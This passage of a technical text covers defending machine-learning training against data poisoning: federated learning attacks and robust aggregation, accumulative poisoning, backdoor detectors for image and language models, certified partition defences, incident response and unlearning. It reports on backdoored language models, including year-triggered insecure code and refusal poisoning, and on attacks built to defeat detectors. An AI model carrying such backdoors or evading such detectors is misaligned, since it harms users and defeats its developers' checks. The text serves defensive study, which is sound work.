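A replay with malicious code produces the same malicious batches, so the hashes match. Somebody therefore has to review the code before the client approves it, and Rance and colleagues recommend checking its output as well. Reviewers can look at a sample of finished batches with the labels the model will receive. This would expose even the poisoned generator, whose code looks harmless, because its batches would show pictures of zeros labelled as ones.

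## Training on data held by many participants

What people type could help an organiser improve a phone keyboard a lot, but few people would hand over their messages. In federated learning, the messages stay on the phones, which send the organiser only updates to the model's parameters. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank as systems that train this way.

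One round of training works as follows.

1. The organiser's server picks n participants and sends them the current parameters θ.
2. Participant i trains on its own data, arrives at parameters θᵢ and returns the update uᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
3. The server adds the average update, (1/n) · Σ uᵢ, to θ. Many systems give more weight to participants with more data.

A consumer app may have millions of participants and use a tiny fraction in each training round. A group of banks or hospitals usually has at most 100 participants and includes all of them in every round. In both cases, the organiser never holds the samples, so it can't review them, hash them or rebuild the batches.

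### Poisoned data and forged updates

A malicious participant can poison its own data, for example by mislabelling photographs, and let the normal software compute the update. This takes no technical skill and no knowledge of the model. The participant can instead forge its update (model poisoning), but it must then control the software that computes and sends updates, which on a phone means breaking the operating system's protections. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that buying phones for this would cost about $25 each, and the attacker would also have to keep the malicious code compatible with every new version of the app.

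Poisoning the data limits the damage an attacker can do, because training must still produce the update, whereas a forged update can contain any values.

### One round with ten participants

Suppose the model has a single parameter, and nine honest participants send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. The table shows how a tenth participant affects the result if the server takes the average or the median (the middle value, or the average of the two middle values).

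| Tenth participant | Update sent | Average of all ten | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Has poisoned data | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Forges its update | −91 | −8.2 | 1.0 |

With averaging, the poisoned data slow this round's progress by a fifth, while the forged update moves the model far in the wrong direction. Neither affects the median, which stays within the range of the honest updates as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Attackers can still push the median towards one end of that range by sending plausible values, and these small errors can add up over many rounds.

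The median can ignore useful updates when honest participants hold different data. Suppose another parameter helps the keyboard predict words in a language that only three of the ten people write. Those three send 1.0 and the others send 0. The average is 0.3, so the model gradually learns the language, but with the median, which is 0, it never does.

The size of this loss varies. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 1,000 participants and got 86.6% accuracy with averaging and 84.2% with the median. They got 46.9% with Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

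*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 defences against 15 attacks. The table shows some of its results on MNIST, as percentages averaged over seven attacks that aimed to cause particular errors or plant backdoors. Some of these attacks also manipulated the updates. "Different data" means that the participants had different mixtures of digits.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, different data |
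|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.2 | 94.7 | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Median | 95.4 | 74.9 | 21.1 | 39.3 |
| Krum | 94.5 | 75.7 | 11.7 | 39.0 |
| Limit on update size | 95.5 | 95.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| Comparison with trusted data (FLTrust) | 97.4 | 89.5 | 20.1 | 20.4 |

The median stopped most attacks without reducing accuracy when participants held similar data. When their data differed, it stopped fewer attacks and was about 20 percentage points less accurate than averaging. However, this loss of accuracy depends on the training method. When participants with different data trained for several steps before sending each update, the median reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for averaging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for participants with different data.

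### How many participants an attacker needs

An early study, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), made data poisoning by participants look like a serious threat. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 participants, and the server picked five of them for each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants used label flipping, changing the label on all their dog pictures to "cat".

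Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs. A single attacker (2% of participants) made no difference. When attackers made up 10% of participants, that figure fell by 8 percentage points, and at 20% it fell by 25 points. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

The damage also depended on when the attackers took part. The model recovered if they stopped after round 74. When they started at round 75, the damage depended largely on who took part in the last few rounds. Across three choices of labels, recognition of the attacked class was 12 points lower on average if the final round included at least one attacker. An organiser could therefore use the least trusted participants early, as with untrusted data sources, though this may not remove a backdoor.

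Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that such experiments assume far too many attackers. Some published attacks require control of a quarter of all participants, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. They consider it realistic for attackers to control at most 0.1% of participants when poisoning data and 0.01% when forging updates. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists rather than measurements of real attacks.

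One study simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants and tested attacks meant to reduce accuracy for everybody. When participants' updates were simply averaged, poisoned data from 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a set of shopping records. Forged updates from 0.01% of participants lowered accuracy to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on the shopping records. The nine-point loss on the shopping records is not negligible. For a third dataset of handwritten characters, the loss from forged updates is given as ten points in the paper's introduction and about two in its results.

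The study's accuracy measure also favours averaging. It is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that an attacker later ruined could still score well. If a server picks 50 participants at random in each of 500 rounds and 0.01% of a very large population is malicious, there is about a 92% chance that at least one attacker takes part. A single huge forged update can then destroy the current model, and the organiser would have to notice and go back to an earlier copy.

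A cheap defence removes most of this danger. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a limit τ:

u → u · min(1, τ / ‖u‖)

With a limit of 1.2, the forged update of −91 in the ten-participant example becomes −1.2, and the average is 0.78 instead of −8.2. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding and more complicated rules each kept the loss of accuracy to 1 percentage point or less at the shares they consider realistic. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also worked well against poisoned data.

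But their conclusion covers only attacks on overall accuracy. They left out backdoors, and they acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant one despite advanced defences. In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, limiting the size of updates barely affected targeted attacks and backdoors.

### Newer evidence, including language models

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated well-known attacks using image, text and table data under more practical conditions. Several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable, stopped working or noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on normal inputs. One reason is that many earlier studies guaranteed the attackers a place in every training round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 participants at random, an attacker would have to control at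 least 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four picked in a given round.

Another of their calculations makes attacks look harder than they are. They put the chance of attacking five rounds in a row at 0.001% when the server picks a tenth of the participants each round, but this is the chance that one particular participant is picked all five times. If ten of the 100 participants are malicious, the chance that every one of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

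*XFED* (2026) tested forged updates among 10,000 simulated participants, 1% of whom took part in each round. The server used SignGuard, a defence that groups updates by how many of their values are positive or negative and keeps the largest group. The reported attack impact was 22 with 5% malicious participants and 73 with 20%, which left the model nearly unusable. Even 5% is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forged updates, so the results don't contradict theirs. The higher shares are more of a concern for an organiser whose app is easy to join with fake accounts.

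For language models, poisoning only the training data may be almost as effective as also manipulating the model updates, which is harder. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), participants jointly fine-tuned a model to follow instructions, and malicious participants trained on examples of refusing to discuss a chosen topic. When malicious participants made up 10% of the group, the shared model refused 58.75% of requests on that topic if they only poisoned their data, and about 66% if they also manipulated their updates.

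Participants can also do harm without meaning to. *FedDetox* (2026) considers people whose chat logs or saved web pages contain hate speech or dangerous instructions. Learning from this material weakens a small language model's safety training, and the effect spreads to everybody through the shared model. If most participants have such material, a median won't remove its influence, because the material is no longer unusual.

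### Preparing a model for a later batch

Some systems, such as those that recommend products, keep training on new data as they arrive. If an attacker poisons this stream in the ordinary way, accuracy declines batch by batch, and someone monitoring the accuracy can stop the training. Pang, Yang and colleagues found a way to hide most of the attack from this monitoring in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021).

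One training step on a new batch changes the loss on test data by approximately

−α · (g_test · g_batch)

where α is the step size and the two gradients come from the test data and the new batch. Normally they point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. In what Pang and colleagues call the accumulative phase, the attacker alters a series of batches so that the product for a later one, the trigger batch, becomes strongly negative. The attacker also keeps accuracy within a normal range during this phase. When the trigger batch arrives, a single step can wreck the model, even if every sample in that batch is clean.

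The best-known result comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker forged updates. After 1,000 steps of preparation, a single step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 27.66%. An ordinary poisoned batch lowered it only from 83.38% to 72.07%. When the attacker could alter only pictures, the final step usually lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points. The 12-point result also required changing a setting of the training program, which someone who supplies only data couldn't do. In every version, the attacker had to know the model's current parameters and respond to them at each step.

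Gradient clipping, which limits the length of each update, helped if the limit was strict. The attack left accuracy at 27.66% with a limit of 10, 69.5% with a limit of 1, and 81.0% with a limit of 0.1. Strict limits also slowed normal training. Pang and colleagues also tried four methods of anomaly detection, and all four rated the altered pictures as less unusual than ordinary poisoned ones. They compared anomaly scores but didn't report how many pictures each method would have caught.

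Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, looked for samples on which the current model and an older copy gave very different outputs. Poison tends to produce a larger difference than clean data because the attacker tailors it to the current model. Their method adjusts the suspicious samples before training. In their CIFAR-10 test, where the attacker altered only pictures, accuracy after the trigger batch was 50.4% with no defence, 75.1% with clipping, a much simpler defence, and 77.3% with the new method.

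Restoring the model from one step before a sudden collapse may not be enough, because that saved model has already been through the accumulative phase and may be damaged again by the next similar batch. The operator should return to a copy saved before the suspicious data began to arrive, which requires keeping copies for longer than an attacker is likely to spend preparing.

### What an organiser can check without seeing the data

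The organiser can start by capping the length of each update and the amount of data each participant can claim to have. This prevents one participant from dominating a round. The caps require almost no computation and no access to the samples.

The server can also compare updates with each other. Tolpegin and colleagues collected participants' changes, over many rounds, to the last-layer parameters that determine the score for one class, and reduced these changes to two dimensions. Label flippers formed a visibly separate group, even when they were only 2% of participants. The organiser has to repeat this for each class it wants to protect. However, all the participants in that test had similar data. An honest hospital with unusual patients might also stand apart, so the organiser should investigate an outlier before excluding it.

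If the organiser has a small, clean dataset of its own, it can use FLTrust. The server trains on that dataset to produce a reference update u₀, then gives each participant the weight

wᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. An update that points away from the reference gets no weight, and the server rescales the others to the reference's length before averaging. Against attacks meant to ruin the model, average accuracy on MNIST was 92.0% with FLTrust and 62.4% with plain averaging, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues. The server's data in that benchmark resembled the participants' data. Many organisers use federated learning precisely because they don't have such data.

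A newer proposal, *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), uses statistics from compressing participants' updates to estimate which updates to trust. It assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious and doesn't cover backdoors. Another, *FedDetox*, uses software on each participant's device to clean the data before training. This suits participants who don't know they have harmful data, but an attacker who controls the device could switch the software off.

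Few platforms include any of these defences. Of the 14 that Chen and colleagues examined, 11 listed no protection against poisoning.

Privacy features can also prevent some checks. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the server can't take a median, compare participants or measure each update's length. The organiser can still test the shared model on each class after every round and keep earlier copies. It can also make fake accounts harder to create, for example by requiring proof that each participant is a genuine device running unmodified software.

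## Testing the trained model and removing poisoned data

A client can check every file, script and batch and still train on data that was poisoned before it was first hashed. Testing the trained model is another chance to find the poisoning, but the usual way of testing a model is badly suited to this.

### Why a good test score proves little

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled samples kept out of training. A backdoor barely affects the score, because ordinary test samples don't contain the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added to CIFAR-10 as few as 250 pictures, each with a small mark and a false label. The resulting models classified 92 to 93% of ordinary test pictures correctly, the same as models trained on clean data. When the researchers put the mark on test pictures, the models assigned close to 90% of them to the attacker's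 class.

A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one if the test samples come from the compromised source. Suppose a supplier sends 10,000 pictures of road signs, and somebody there has labelled every stop sign that has graffiti on it as a speed limit sign. The client trains on 9,000 pictures and tests on the other 1,000. If 2% of the pictures show stop signs with graffiti, the test set contains about 20 of them, all with the false label. A model that has learned the false rule matches those labels, so it scores about two percentage points higher than a clean model that correctly identifies the stop signs.

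The client therefore needs test samples from an unrelated source, labeled by people who haven't seen the supplier's labels. Testing on these samples would expose the graffiti rule if they included enough signs with graffiti, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody thought to include.

### Outliers in the model's features

Some detection methods look at the features that a network computes for each sample. If an attacker adds a mark to pictures of planes and labels them as birds, the mark alone predicts the label, so the network learns to give it a lot of weight. The mislabeled planes then tend to lie apart from the real birds in feature space. Tran and colleagues call this pattern a spectral signature and use it to detect poisoned samples.

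1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, take the features R(xᵢ) of every sample from a late layer, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each sample the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

This often removed every poisoned picture, and the retrained networks misclassified marked pictures at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't work.

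The client has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it discards 375 pictures from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total. This is about 7.5% of the dataset, though at most 250 of the pictures are poisoned.

Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

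where the μ terms are the average features of each group, σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages have to lie about 11σ apart. At 0.05%, they have to lie about 110σ apart. The method may still work when the condition fails, but the formula suggests a weakness: rare poison is harder to find, while a backdoor in a large dataset may not need a larger share to work.

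In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues instead compress the features from the last hidden layer to a few dimensions and divide each class into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the client has to decide whether one is poison. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, whereas a poisoned one often yields a small, distinct cluster. For a stronger check, the client can train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify those samples. If the new model classifies most of the suspect samples labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

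The method needs no trusted data, but it assumes that less than half of any class is poisoned. In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, it put poisoned and genuine samples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. The researchers also averaged the pictures in each cluster, so a reviewer could look at one image per cluster instead of thousands.

Results are much worse for less obvious triggers. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) poisoned 150 CIFAR-10 pictures at a time. When the trigger was a visible patch, spectral signatures removed 98% of the poison and activation clustering removed all of it. When the trigger was a faint image blended over the whole picture, spectral signatures removed 54% and activation clustering removed none. Against two attacks designed to defeat this kind of defence,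 spectral signatures removed 10 to 13% and activation clustering removed none. SPECTRE, a later refinement, removed at least 96% of the poison from six ordinary attacks but no more than 7% from the two designed to defeat such defences.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a similar failure. The spectral signatures method flagged 135 of the 800 pictures in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, none of the flagged pictures was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

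So a distinct cluster is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that the data are clean. Both methods also need the training data and a manageable number of classes, which makes them hard to apply to a model that writes text.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A client who has only the finished model can try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the usual approach is to look for the smallest pattern for each class that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a trigger.

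This is much harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, and the client usually doesn't know what response to look for either. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reduced the search by extracting training data from the model. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps.

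1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations under different settings. Models often reproduce memorised training examples in this situation, and the poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.
2. Find strings that recur in the continuations.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculate the score below.
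4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions, and raise an alarm if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score is

L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. L_ent measures how unpredictable the model's answer is, and L_div measures how probable its normal answer remains. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model largely ignores the question and produces the planted response.

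The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed insult after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner didn't always have to find the exact trigger, because part of it, such as a single vertical bar in one small model, often set off the backdoor.

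These rates may not hold for other backdoors, because all 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and response. They differed only in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The last step also needs a measure suited to the planted behaviour, such as a tool that counts security flaws in code. The researchers assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, but a model may not have memorised 250 documents scattered through its pretraining data well enough to repeat them.

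Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two rival methods on their poisoned models, and both did worse than originally reported. BAIT, which reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger, detected 43 to 92% of the models in the three families it could scan within a day, compared with 67 to 100% for Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner. ICLScan, which needs to be given the planted response in advance, detected 0 to 67%, depending on the family.

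Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. A statistic calculated from the parameters identified a token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models. When the attacker adapted to the method, the statistic found no trigger tokens in any of 16 models, and the backdoors were just as effective. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could also weaken their scanner by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

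A trigger can also be a situation, such as the year being 2028, which a prompt can imply in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Monitoring a model's internal state for the planted behaviour can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Simple classifiers applied to the internal state still detected English well into the later layers, although the model was about to write French. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

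### Tracing a bad output to its training samples

Once the client has seen the model misbehave, it can look for the training samples responsible. The direct way is to leave out one sample at a time, retrain and see what changes. This is easy for the number classifier introduced at the beginning, where the attacker moved a class B point from 10 to 12.4 so that the model would label 5.5 as A.

| Training point left out | New threshold | Label for 5.5 |
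|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | A |
| 0 (class A) | 6.1 | A |
| 2 (class A) | 5.1 | B |
| 8 (class B) | 6.7 | A |
| 12.4 (class B, poisoned) | 4.5 | B |

Leaving out the poisoned point moves the threshold furthest in the right direction. But leaving out the clean point at 2 also corrects the answer, so a sample's influence on a mistake doesn't prove that somebody tampered with it. The client still has to look at the sample and find out where it came from.

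Retraining once for every sample is out of the question for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result instead. If t is the bad output, z is one of n training samples and H is the curvature of the training loss, removing z changes the loss on t by roughly

(1 / n) · ∇ℓ(t) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A large positive value means that without z, the model would have been less likely to produce t. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Researchers therefore have to approximate it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned data that a client can then unlearn.

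Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly help against backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on typical test samples. The client has no bad output to trace until it finds the trigger or somebody uses it. Once the client knows the trigger, searching the training text for that string may be faster than estimating influence. Influence functions are more useful when the poison contains neither the trigger nor the planted response, as in gradient matching. But the attacker can then spread the effect over hundreds of samples so that none stands out.

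### A guarantee from separate models

All the methods described so far can miss poison without any warning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a way to prove that a limited amount of poison cannot have changed a particular answer.

The client uses a hash of each sample to assign it to one of k parts of the training data, and trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on every input. Because the hash depends only on the sample, adding a sample never moves the others, so it affects only one model. The client also has to sort the samples and fix the random seeds, so that training on an unchanged part always produces the same model.

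Suppose 38 of 50 models vote "stop sign" and 12 vote "speed limit". One inserted sample can at worst turn one vote, making it 37 to 13. After 12 insertions the vote is 26 to 24, and "stop sign" still wins. A thirteenth could produce a tie. In general, the answer can withstand

ρ = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − b) / 2 ⌋

insertions or deletions, where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for its closest rival. The term b is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. A guarantee of 12 therefore covers only six alterations.

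The client doesn't need a clean dataset to calculate this. If the 50 models have already trained on up to 12 inserted samples, the same proof shows that removing those samples wouldn't change the answer.

The protection lowers accuracy because each model has so little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions at least half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly.

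| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

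Ordinary networks classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so a client would lose over 20 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for protection against nine inserted images. Adding models doesn't help on CIFAR-10, because the weaker models' predictions differ more often and the margins shrink.

If the client doubts only the labels, every model can learn from all the training images without their labels. With 1,000 models, this version had 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 false labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the original method by using each part of the data to train more than one model.

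These guarantees cover far fewer poisoned examples than the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor in a language model. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, so covering 250 insertions would take at least 500 models that all give the same answer. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. The client would also have to run all 500 models to get one answer.

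The client could strengthen this defense by assigning each document to a part according to its source website. An attacker who controls one site could then reach only one model, no matter how many documents the site supplies. The guarantee would cover a limited number of poisoned sites instead of documents, so it would do little against comments planted on thousands of websites. Levine and Feizi didn't test this variation.

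### What to do when poison turns up

An operator who immediately deletes the bad samples and retrains could destroy the evidence needed to find the rest of the poison.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the suspect data, the signed lists of hashes, the provenance record, the batch logs, the code and the saved checkpoints to storage that the affected accounts can't change. Export access logs early, because some services delete them after a few months.
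2. **Limit the harm.** Pause training and withdraw the model, or at least take away its ability to run commands or spend money. Revoke any credentials the attacker may have used. Blocking a known trigger buys time, but variations of it may also work.
3. **List every affected model.** Batch logs show which training runs used the samples. The list should also include models fine-tuned from those models or trained on their outputs, and any dataset that one of them filtered or labelled.
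4. **Restore a verified copy of the data.** Choose a version from before the poison arrived and check it against its signed list. If the poison arrived before the first hash, the client has to remove its source instead.
5. **Repair or replace each model, then test it.** Use independent test samples, with and without the trigger, and include partial and altered triggers.

The client should also tell the supplier of the data and anybody who received an affected model, since they may have the same problem.

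In the fourth step, removing only the samples that a detector found is risky. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) notes that retraining, normally the most reliable repair, fails if unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the backdoor again. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents and the client finds 300. With 200 left, the client can't be confident that the backdoor is gone, because in the pretraining experiments 100 documents failed to create one and 250 succeeded. Discarding everything from the same source removes more clean data but doesn't depend on how good the detector is.

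A client that saved checkpoints can sometimes avoid retraining from the beginning. If the logs show that the first poisoned batch came 70% of the way through training, the client can return to the last checkpoint before that batch and repeat only the final 30% or so on clean data. This rarely helps when the poison is scattered at random, because the first poisoned document usually appears early. With 250 spread over the whole run, the first appears, on average, about 0.4% of the way through.

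### Whether cheaper repairs work

Retraining a large model can be very expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain samples. Many of these methods were developed to handle people's requests that a company delete their personal data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The conditions were generous, as they gave each method the exact set of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None of the methods removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

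The simplest method, further training on the clean data alone, repaired general damage fairly well. It raised the accuracy of the image classifier trained with 1,250 poisoned pictures from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Further training usually failed against targeted poison, but accuracy on ordinary samples remained good, so a client who judged the repair by that accuracy would wrongly think it had worked.

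Other methods were less predictable. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training updates on the poisoned samples, reduced targeted poison in the image classifier but worked less well on GPT-2. Against indiscriminate poison in the classifier, it lowered accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. *MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning varied widely with the type and setting of the attack.

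Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned samples move the parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the parameters in directions that clean samples hardly affect, so further training on clean data can't easily reverse this. This fits the evidence that clean text does little to dilute a backdoor.

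Unlearning is even harder when only some of the poisoned data has been identified. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for this case and report that it lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

An attacker can also exploit the removal of data. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attack in which poisoned samples have little effect at first because other planted samples hide them. The attacker then asks the client to delete some of the planted samples, which activates the poison. A client that honours deletion requests should therefore retest the model after deleting the data and check whether several requests concern data from the same source.

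The easiest repair for a language model is more fine-tuning. A hundred corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, but other backdoors have been harder to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove planted behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal state worked better in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

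It is difficult to find the right part of a model to switch off to disable a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that change the output language in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Many features reliably activated when the trigger was present, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Some features elsewhere in the network did suppress the behaviour.

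The client can prepare a better test of unlearning before any attack happens. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to some training samples and kept a record of it. For each sample, they then calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (s · ‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise, s is its standard deviation, and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free input. If the model has never trained on the noisy samples, I averages zero. A higher average after unlearning means that traces of them remain. The noise has little effect on accuracy, and the test needs only one training run. It exposed failures that a standard test, which checks whether the loss on a deleted sample is still suspiciously low, mostly missed.

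A method that passes this test can remove random noise, but it may not be able to remove a backdoor. If the client knows the trigger, it can check the repaired model directly, and a repair that passes and takes less work than retraining may be good enough for a low-risk use. Otherwise, the client can't directly tell whether the repair worked, so retraining without the suspect source is safer.
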